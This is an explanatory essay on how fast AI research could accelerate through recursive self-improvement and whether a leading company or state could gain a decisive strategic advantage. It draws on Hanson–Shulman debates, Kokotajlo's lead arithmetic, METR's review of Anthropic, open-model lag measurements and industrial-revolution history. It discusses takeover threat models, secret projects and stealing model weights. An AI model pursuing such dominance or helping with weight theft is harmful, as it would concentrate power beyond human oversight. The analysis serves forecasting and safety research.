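James Miller, another participant, then suggested that a lagging firm could borrow. Suppose firm A has a cost-effective em design and firm B will need a lot of time and capital to develop one. A dollar invested in A earns more, but if investors expect B to make an economic profit in the long run, B can raise all the money it wants, so A's higher earnings give it no financial advantage. Shulman replied that lenders would also have to believe they would be repaid. He expected governments to seize a project like this if they learned of it, and thought that creditors might be unable to enforce a debt against a firm that had succeeded.

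Miller's point describes today's AI industry well. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, which depends on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. A company that is behind can therefore buy chips on much the same scale as the leader, as long as chips are for sale.

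Borrowed money buys more computers (*h*), though, and doesn't add to the follower's stock of research (*s*). A follower with half the leader's stock of research needs twice as many computers to run the same number of researchers if *b* is 1, and four times as many if *b* is 2. Miller's answer therefore works well when the gap in software is small and less well as the gap widens. A follower far behind in software would do better to learn the leader's methods than to outspend it.

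### The same question for AI

For AI that doesn't copy a brain, the corresponding quantity is usually called *r*, following a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Forethought's follow-up, defines *r* as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. A doubling of software means any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies on the same computers. This makes *r* the same quantity as Shulman's *b*, and progress again accelerates only if *r* is above 1.

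Forethought's model, however, accelerates more gently. In Shulman's equation, twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. Forethought assumes that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts and that they need computers for experiments. At its median values, ten times as many researchers only about double the pace of progress. With r at 2.5, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles in Forethought's model, compared with fewer than two times in Shulman's equation.

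Forethought estimates a roughly 60 percent chance that, after a company fully automates its AI research, more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year. The estimate comes from a simulation that starts with AI able to replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, all thinking 30 times as fast. The simulation draws four uncertain inputs at random, holds computing power constant and lets only the software improve.

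| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Number of times the pace doubles when parallel research labour doubles | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits, in years of recent progress | 6 to 16 | 11 |

In 57 percent of the runs, at least three years of progress happened within one year, and in 41 percent they happened within four months. In 18 percent, ten years of progress happened within one year. For comparison, the step from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT took about three years.

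Fitting three years of progress into one depends much less on a high r than fitting in ten years does. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and half to more computing power, so with computing power held constant, three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. A company whose software progress suddenly became eight times as fast would achieve that within nine months, even if the pace never rose again, so a self-sustaining explosion isn't necessary.

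The median r of 1.2 is also shaky. Forethought started from the research group Epoch AI's work on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. It raised this figure to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and then to 4, to allow for improvements made after the main training run. It then lowered the figure to 3 because experiments would no longer get more computing power each year, to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scale of hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because the returns to research would probably worsen by 2030. Without the adjustment for improvements after training, the same calculation ends below 1. Forethought calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the exact numbers.

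### Why the returns might fall

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion might not follow even if machines did all the research, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, firms have needed more and more researchers just to keep progress steady.

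Better AI also increases the supply of researchers, so these histories are less discouraging for AI than they look. But they suggest that the increase would have to be large to offset the difficulties they record.

Growth could also accelerate for a while and then stop. Suppose a training run uses half its computing on one process and half on another, and machine researchers can improve only the first. Even if they eliminated all the computing the first process needs, the whole run would become only twice as efficient. Other improvements have low limits. If code already gets half the performance a chip can deliver, research can at most double its speed. A leader might make spectacular progress for a year from gains like these and then have to wait for people to solve the remaining problems.

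Hanson expected something similar with ems. He thought developers would easily find several orders of magnitude of efficiency gains at first, but that further gains would quickly get hard to find. In Shulman's terms, *b* would start high and then fall. In Forethought's simulation, *r* also falls, reaching zero when software hits its limits, so the disagreement is mostly about how far away those limits are. Forethought expects a software explosion to last through at least several tenfold improvements in efficiency, while Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt it would last through more than one. If Erdil and Barnett are right, machine research could make a leader's software about ten times as efficient before progress slowed and followers began to catch up.

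Lack of computing power could stop the process sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others finding that better algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. If new algorithms help only when there are more computers, a laboratory with a fixed stock of computers will run out of algorithms it can use, however good its machine researchers are. The advantage would then shift to whichever company or country can build data centres fastest, which might not be the one with the best software. But Cunningham and colleagues also mention the possibility that researchers developed algorithms for large training runs because they expected to have more computers, in which case a fixed stock of computers might be less of a limit.

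### Is the loop already running?

Public benchmarks show what AI systems can do, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside the companies can show how much those systems speed up AI development. That evidence was still thin in early 2026. METR, an independent group that assesses risks from AI, reports in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged that Claude couldn't easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers mainly on the basis of a survey of 16 staff.

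In September, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI companies were to the threshold. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and asked how much each extra point raises research productivity. An algorithmic improvement equivalent to 2.7 times as much computing adds about 6.5 points. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so the team assumed that raising effort by a given percentage raises efficiency by about the same percentage. To sustain the acceleration without more people or computers, those 6.5 points must therefore multiply research effort by about 2.7, which is roughly 15 percent per point.

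They estimated the actual figure at about 9 percent per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported working four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded.

The gap between 9 and 15 is not very reassuring. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. If inputs still triple, that figure lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and making engineers faster raises total research output by less, because research also needs computers for experiments. We can't tell from the calculation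 whether the industry has passed the threshold, though they think the return to each extra point has been rising.

AI companies have also begun to measure how much of the work their systems do. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported that by August 2026 Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In over 90 percent of the work, it at least did large parts under close direction. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. These figures are partly Claude's assessment of itself. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew up about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, then one Claude model studied how the company did them while another rated the level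 of automation.

AI can do a large share of research work without making the research much faster. Claude now writes so much of Anthropic's code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). At OpenAI, agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Their results were uneven across types of work, with success on 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users.

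OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power. If they judged this correctly, a rival laboratory without such agents could compensate with about 43 percent more computing power. That is expensive, but well within what Miller's borrower might manage.

### A doubling of pace at Anthropic

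The most direct evidence on speed comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in the second half of 2026. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and in August it said it didn't believe its models had reached it. METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

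Much of the case rests on test scores for all of Anthropic's models, including three internal ones that are better than any public model. Around October 2025, the scores began rising roughly twice as fast. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted so long. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version, so outsiders have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

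Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. In a filing for a sale of shares, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, as quoted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

Even if the pace has doubled, the loop may not be self-sustaining. When r is below 1, the arrival of useful machine researchers still raises the pace, which then declines as ideas get harder to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a threshold much like Cunningham's and concludes that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a system has crossed it. Delays in the loop can also hide a crossing for some time. Stronger evidence would be a pace that kept rising while the number of researchers and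 computers stayed the same. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is some reason to expect the pace to keep rising, but it is based on only about a year of data from one company.

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its rivals. If those rivals have sped up as much, the order of the companies and the months between them may not have changed. But a company six months behind would now be missing what used to be a year's progress. Cunningham and colleagues also worry that AI companies with fairly small differences in technical skill could end up with large differences in capability and power.

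Anthropic is also in the position that Hanson and Shulman argued about, since it sells access to Claude while using better models itself. A rival that rents the public version, where Anthropic allows this, gets a research assistant that is older than Anthropic's own by however long Anthropic waits to release a model. If progress doubles in speed and the wait stays the same, the rival's assistant will be twice as far behind in capability.

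## How leads are kept or lost through secrecy, leaks and copying

Shulman's growth model assumes that each of two projects knows only what its own researchers have found out. Real competitors read each other's papers, hire each other's staff, study each other's products and sometimes steal from each other. How much knowledge leaks in these ways, and how quickly, affects whether a project that starts a year behind stays a year behind.

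### Hanson's race to build ems

Hanson described how he expected such a race to go in *Emulations Go Foom*, a November 2008 blog post that he debated with Shulman, Miller and Yudkowsky. He thought the exclusive right to make ems for less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars, but doubted that anyone could persuade investors to risk a trillion dollars on a 1 percent chance of success. He expected dozens of groups to try once a 1 percent chance cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade, and the rest would learn from their failures.

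Once one project produces an em that is clearly sane and cooperative, its lead over rivals depends on how many different ways there are to emulate a brain. If every project had used a different method, the others would have to retool before they could copy the winner. Hanson couldn't imagine that many methods, and he expected the rush of investment after a first success to fund followers too. He therefore found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

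A lead of a year seems plausible if the followers lack only knowledge. If they have computers and brain scans but haven't worked out how connections between cells change, learning that someone has found the answer, and roughly how, might save them most of the work. But if they lack a scanning plant, they would still have to build one after learning the winner's method, and could stay several years behind.

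The team that builds the first em could also lose its lead afterward. It would next have to make ems cheaper, and Hanson expected most of the savings to come from thousands of small improvements. Different teams could be the first to build an em, the first to sell one and the first to sell them cheaply. A company with the best neuroscientists could lose to one that was better at dealing with chip suppliers and regulators.

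Selling ems would spread the knowledge further. A buyer who runs an em on its own computers holds a working copy of the whole product, and suppliers and regulators have to know something about it too. Hanson expected projects to accept the risk of more leaks because they would be unable to resist the revenue. He concluded that enough information about progress would keep leaking to limit anyone's lead.

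### Keeping the secret

Shulman replied that organisations often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and mentioned Google, the investment firm Renaissance and the armed forces. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atom bombs, had trouble keeping secrets from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported communism, but it kept them better from Nazi Germany. Hanson said he had claimed only that human projects leak far more to each other than humans ever did to chimpanzees, not that nobody keeps secrets.

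Both men could be right, since a leader might keep its methods secret for six months and still be less than a year ahead. They disagreed more about what a leader could do in six months. An em running at a thousand times human speed would experience that time as 500 years.

Secrecy also depends on how many people the leader has to trust. Shulman imagined a state that scans only a few people, chosen for loyalty as well as skill. It tests their copies exhaustively and regularly restores the copies from saved versions so that their values don't drift. Hanson thought a project run for profit would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He noted that even twins fight. Shulman called the profit motive "a big if", again because he expected governments to step in.

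Copying workers leaves the leader with fewer characters to judge, but it makes a misjudgement worse, because an argument or threat that sways one copy may sway all of them. If a project has scanned its own engineers, a thief who steals one file also gets a worker who is an expert on the project's methods.

Shulman also saw a way for the project to earn money without letting the em software leave its own computers. Fast ems could write music, books and computer games, which the project would sell through a website without revealing who had made them. Many AI companies now do something similar. They sell access to a "closed" model over the internet but keep its weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model, private. Other developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download.

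Selling a service probably protects the secret less well for AI than it would for ems. A rival would learn very little about how to emulate a brain from a novel written by an em, but a customer can train a new model on the answers of an existing one. This technique, called distillation, can reproduce some of the existing model's abilities without access to its weights.

### A lead of months in a gradual transition

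Hanson thought leaks would stop anyone from getting far ahead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that the leader might not need to be far ahead, even in a gradual transition. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's forecast of something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He inferred from military history that, at several points, a thirty-year technological lead would have been enough for one great power to conquer the rest of the world. If progress runs ten times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage, and if it runs a hundred times faster, 0.3 years (under four months) should be enough.

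In response to a common objection, Kokotajlo argued that a project can get far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, because it can use everything its rivals publish as well as its own secrets. Suppose the world makes 100 discoveries, of which 95 are public and five are made and hidden by the leader. Although the leader made only five, it has all 100, while everyone else has 95.

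The leader has to keep its secrets long enough to benefit from them. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research would, because they depend on people and institutions. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still made its first bomb four years after the United States. He thought investors, a parent company or a government could support a secretive project for about five years. Under Christiano's assumptions about speed, Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more.

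In Kokotajlo's example, the leading AI companies stop publishing and the first is a year ahead of the second. Leaks cut this lead to six months about halfway through. Kokotajlo equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but if progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, they would equal only 5 to 50 years. They would reach his thirty-year standard only if progress were at least sixty times as fast.

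Readers of the post also pointed out that secrecy is expensive. Companies usually benefit from each other's private discoveries by buying products that contain them. A project that sells nothing has less money to buy these products, and in a fast-growing economy a fixed budget soon becomes small compared with everyone else's. A government could avoid this by taxing the growing economy to pay for a secret project, so secrecy seems more practical for states than for firms.

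### Two cars on a ramp

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo corrected what he called a big mistake in his argument about decisive strategic advantage (DSA). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

He compared two projects to identical cars accelerating up the same ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. A three-second gap is 30 metres at 10 metres a second and 90 metres at 30 metres a second. The distance triples, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. Two equally equipped projects that share nothing behave the same way in Shulman's growth model.

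Much of what speeds up a project comes from outside it. Kokotajlo supposed that the leading project makes only 10 percent of its discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research. He compared public research to a strong wind that pushes the leading car and the one behind it equally. Both cars speed up, but the distance between them hardly grows, so the second car covers it in less time. If the wind took both cars from 10 to 30 metres a second and left them 30 metres apart, the lead would fall from three seconds to one.

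The same arithmetic applies to research. If one unit is a year's progress at the old pace, a leader with three units of private knowledge is three years ahead of a follower that gains one unit a year. If public research speeds up until the follower gains ten units a year, the same three units give a lead of 0.3 years, or under four months. The leader would need thirty private units to stay three years ahead.

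Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader makes only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through such a transition would be almost as hard as growing it into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century. In the discussion that followed, he said the corrected argument led to nearly the opposite conclusion. The more widely progress is spread among projects, the less likely any of them will be able to dominate.

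### Does the lead needed shrink as well?

The correction doesn't by itself show that faster progress makes dominance harder. Faster progress shortens the leader's time lead, but on Kokotajlo's account it also shortens the time lead that dominance requires. If a thirty-year lead is enough for dominance at one unit of progress a year, a three-year lead is enough at ten units a year. Either lead amounts to thirty private units. A leader with three private units has a tenth of what it needs at either pace, so the two effects cancel.

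A reader asked whether dominance depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that it would be a "super cool confirmation" if someone found that the lead in years needed for dominance had fallen in step with the rise in ideas produced per year. Until someone does, it is only an assumption that the two changes cancel out.

If the two effects cancel, the outcome depends on how much private knowledge the leader adds during the transition. Suppose the leader starts with three units of private knowledge and gains ten more a year for three years. The follower learns some of these from public work or leaks and matches others with its own discoveries. The table shows what happens when the follower misses the rest.

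| Share of the leader's gains that the follower misses | Leader's private units after three years | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Under 4 months |
| 10% | 6 | 8 months |
| 30% | 12 | About 21 months |
| 45% | 16.5 | 3 years |
| 90% | 30 | 30 years |

If the follower misses 10 percent, the leader's private knowledge doubles, but its time lead falls from three years to eight months. The leader needs to keep 45 percent from the follower just to stay three years ahead, and 90 percent to reach thirty units.

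Kokotajlo still thought that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably be enough for a single company to become dominant. In the example, the company would have 12 private units after three years and need nine years to reach 30. It would get there sooner if the pace kept rising. His estimate might also be right if the standard of 30 units, which comes from a rough comparison between warships and aircraft of different periods, is too strict.

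In the table, a fixed share of the leader's knowledge stays private, but secrets might instead leak after a fixed delay. Suppose every discovery takes a year to reach the follower, whatever the pace of research. If the leader's pace rises from one unit of knowledge a year to ten, its private knowledge also grows from one unit to ten, though its time lead is still a year. Faster progress then helps the leader, as Kokotajlo originally argued.

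Another reader defended this possibility, arguing that leaks and spying are largely social processes and may not speed up as much as technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would be enough to overcome the automatic shortening of leads. The delay also may not stay fixed. If machines do the research, the follower's machines can rediscover whatever the leader is hiding, and they will do so faster as they improve.

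Some uses of a lead may not speed up either. If building weapons factories or winning over allies takes a year, a leader that is four months ahead won't finish before its rivals catch up, however many secrets it has.

### How large leads are now

Nobody can count private ideas directly, but several groups measure how long followers take to match the leaders' test scores. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* focuses on cyberattacks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has newer cyber results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models across several fields. It judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Signal and Syntax reports an earlier CAISI result for another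 Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Follower and leader | Tests | Period or date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models behind closed models | Many benchmarks | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open models behind closed models | Many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Open models behind closed models | Cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
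| Open models behind closed models | Cyber benchmarks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier | Several fields | May 2026 | About 8 months | Signal and Syntax |
| GLM-5.2 behind US models | Several fields | July 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Chinese models behind US models | Many benchmarks | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

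The rows overlap, because the leading open models in the 2026 tests are Chinese.

For each day, Epoch takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date when the best model of any kind was no better. Scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test results. It treats the open model as level with an older model if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This gives an average lag of four months, while a stricter test that requires the open model's actual score to be higher gives six. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. By the stricter test, open models were therefore at least five months behind on the day Kimi K2.6 came out, and the lag grew by a day each day until a better open model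 was released.

The longer estimate fits the other evidence better. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't tune their models to pass, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its data are imperfect, and private tests often run open models through outside providers, which may make the models perform worse. But six to eight months seems a better general estimate than four.

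Shorter estimates of a lead often measure the age of the model that a follower has matched, which doesn't show how far the best model has moved on. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. By then the best closed model scored 60.

AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program, with five attempts at each. It also asked them to attack simulated networks, including one of about 20 machines that takes 32 steps to attack and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the 32-step attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it rests on few simulated networks, but it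 may be more relevant to the balance of power, since carrying out a plan usually takes many steps.

The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched also came out before the jumps in cyber ability that AISI saw in April 2026. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI found through most of 2025, but AISI didn't claim that open models would match the newer jumps as quickly. Epoch's October finding of a 6 to 7 month lag for the later GLM-5.3 suggests that they haven't.

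China's average lag of seven months would be worth the thirty years of the Industrial Revolution in Kokotajlo's original argument only if progress ran about fifty times faster than it did then. The United States would also have to keep its seven-month lead while progress accelerated that much.

### Has faster progress shortened the lag?

These measurements also help test whether secrets leak after a fixed delay. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If the leaders had only a fixed stock of secrets, this faster progress should have shortened the lag in months. But Epoch's average lag rose slightly, from three months to four, and the gap in scores grew from about 7 points to 8. This looks more like a fixed delay, in which case further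 acceleration would favour the leader. The evidence is weak, however, because the changes are small and the lag on cyber tasks fell between 2025 and July 2026.

The top place on the index changes hands much more often. Epoch AI found in July 2026 that GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, and that no model since had led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

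This doesn't mean that the second company is seven weeks behind. The figures describe models, and a company can replace its own leading model, as OpenAI did when it followed o3 with o3-pro. Staggered releases can also change the leader when companies are equally good. Two such companies that each release a model every four months, two months apart, would swap the top place every two months. The rapid turnover is evidence against a large gap at the top, but it doesn't give a good estimate of the gap's size.

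### Other ways to compare countries

Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, a figure from Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It is hard to convert that percentage into a lead measured in time. The survey also lists ratings from the Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points and Alibaba, the highest-rated Chinese company listed, had 1,449. This difference implies that voters would prefer Anthropic's model in about 58 percent of direct comparisons. That is close, but people comparing two answers may not notice which model could run a research project for a week.

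Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, while the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, about one-eleventh as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored only 1.8 points lower on Epoch's index. It also scored 22 points higher than the original GPT-4 with little more than a quarter of the computing. Epoch calls the GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if it's several times too high, Moonshot got a similar score with much less computing. Good methods had either spread to China or arisen there independently.

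Companies need chips for experiments and for serving customers as well as for training, so a country's share of the world's computing power can't be inferred from a single training run. That share would matter more once machines did most of the research. A country with ten times as many chips could then run ten times as many equally good machine researchers, and neither leaks nor clever training methods would remove that advantage. Two countries could therefore be close in test scores but progress at very different speeds from then on.

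### What the measurements miss

All of these comparisons depend on what developers release. Epoch includes only models with enough public test results, and notes that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. METR, as described earlier, found three internal models at Anthropic that were better than any public one. If a company withholds its best model for three months, a rival that is six months behind the public frontier is nine months behind the company. The rival may also have unreleased models, which would narrow the gap.

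Restricted access causes a similar problem. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai was giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments. By October, Epoch ranked it the best open-weight model on its cyber index. In August, the public and the selected partners could therefore have measured different lags for the same model.

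Distillation makes it harder to predict what would happen if the leaders stopped selling access to their models. You can't tell from a test score whether a developer caught up through its own research or by training on a rival model's answers. Followers who depend on those answers would fall further behind if the leading companies stopped selling access, as they do in Kokotajlo's example. Today's lags arise while the leaders are selling access to very good models, so followers may take longer to catch up with a secret project than those lags suggest.

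A follower that stole the leader's model weights would close most of the gap between them in a day, and no public test would show it if the follower kept the model private. Followers' own models might make such theft easier. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 beat the American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security weaknesses, and Epoch AI found that it could turn unreleased Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

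Anyone who stole a model would need enough computers to run it and might not know how to train the next one. But a model that could do AI research would help the thief build its successor.

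## What earlier transitions did to inequality between groups

Some groups have started earlier than others in every big technological change, and we know roughly how they ended up. That is useful evidence about machine intelligence if we can decide which changes resemble it. Researchers disagree about which ones do, and their conclusions about inequality between groups depend largely on the precedent they choose.

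### Hanson's growth modes

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson divides human history into three growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubled at a fairly steady rate. During about two million years of foraging, the population grew from around 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million modern humans, doubling about every 250,000 years. Farming began about 10,000 years ago, and the farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. In the last few centuries, the doubling time of world output has fallen to about 15 years, 60 times as fast as in the farming era.

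If the next transition brings a similar speed-up, Hanson expects the economy to double in between a week and a month. If it is as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, he thinks output would begin doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

The week-to-month figure doesn't quite follow from the others, because speeding up a 15-year doubling by 60 to 250 times gives about three weeks to three months. The shorter range is closer to the results in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000), which fits curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. In Hanson's preferred model, the world is still in the middle of the change from farming to industry, and the industrial economy's underlying doubling time is 6.3 years. That model gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks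 for the next period of growth. A simpler model in the paper fits the past almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, and gives a range of 18 days to four years.

The pattern is much better evidence for faster growth than for any particular speed. In the December 2000 version of the paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. Most of the early data are also guesses. Hanson estimated prehistoric output from population estimates by assuming that people lived near subsistence. In the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one economic modeller wrote that the data are too bad for elaborate mathematics to be clearly better than verbal argument. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether forecasters should rely on the very long acceleration or on the slower growth of recent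 decades.

Hanson's preferred model in the 2000 paper also estimates how sharply each mode gave way to the next. Farming replaced foraging abruptly, which he explains by their competition for the same land and labour. Industry arrived gradually because it and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm tools. People who kept farming could therefore gain from industry, whereas foragers couldn't gain from a neighbour's fields. Machine minds able to do any job would compete with human workers much as farmers competed with foragers, though a country that owned some of the machines could still do well.

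### Who gained from going first

In two blog posts in June 2008, Hanson argued that first movers have gained less from each successive transition. *History of Transition Inequality* gives his evidence, which is mostly about descendants. Everyone alive today seems to descend from groups of a few thousand people at most, and later waves of explorers from Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones. The first farmers gained less. Hanson estimated that invading farmers supplied about 20 to 50 percent of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali, and locals who learned to farm supplied the rest.

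By this measure, industry gave the smallest advantage of all. Western Europe had about 18 percent of the world's population in 1500 and about 4 percent when Hanson was writing. Many Europeans emigrated, but he thought it unlikely that more than half of people today descend from the Western Europeans of 1500. Their share of humanity's ancestry can therefore hardly have tripled. (Hanson put the limit at 2.5 times.)

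The figure for farming now looks too low for at least part of Europe. *Ancient genomes indicate population replacement in Early Neolithic Britain* (Brace et al., 2019) found little trace of the local foragers in the DNA of Britain's first farmers.

A larger problem with counting descendants is that it captures a group's advantage well only when people live near subsistence, where better technology means more surviving children. Industrial countries instead became richer and had smaller families. Hanson noted in his 2000 paper that wealth has grown faster than population in the last century or so, and he concedes in his post that Western Europe gained more in GDP than in descendants. A reader of the post objected that the relevant inequality was in power. Measured by income or weapons, the first industrial countries may have gained a larger advantage over outsiders than the first farmers did.

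The trend also rests on only four cases, beginning with the first multicellular organisms. In Hanson's list, each case has a smaller advantage than the one before. Four cases in random order would line up this way one time in 24. That would be moderately good evidence if he had chosen the cases and the measure in advance, but he chose both knowing the history.

### What happened after Britain industrialised

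Hanson also claimed that Britain, which started the Industrial Revolution, did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained more relative to outsiders. Estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch (1982), in *International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980*, let us check this claim. The early estimates are rough, but the changes are large.

| Share of world manufacturing | 1750 | 1830 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
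|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9% | 9.5% | 22.9% | 18.5% | 13.6% |
| Germany | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8.5% | 13.2% | 14.8% |
| United States | 0.1% | 2.4% | 14.7% | 23.6% | 32.0% |
| China | 32.8% | 29.8% | 12.5% | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| India | 24.5% | 17.6% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Britain's share rose twelvefold in 130 years and then fell as other countries caught up. The United States had overtaken Britain by 1900, and Germany had done so by 1913.

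Part of this reflects population, so output per person is a better measure of each country's progress. Bairoch sets Britain's level in 1900 at 100. In 1750 Britain was at 10 and both Germany and China were at 8. By 1860 Britain had reached 64, Germany 15 and China only 4. In 1913 the figures were 115, 85 and 3. Britain's output per person was therefore more than four times Germany's in 1860 but less than one and a half times by 1913, while its lead over China grew to almost forty times.

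The same figures can be used to measure Britain's lead in years. In 1860 Germany was about sixty years behind, at roughly the level Britain had reached in 1800. In 1913 it was still more than thirty years behind, at roughly Britain's level of 1880. Yet Germany was by then a formidable military rival, so a long lead in average output evidently doesn't guarantee an equally long lead in military strength.

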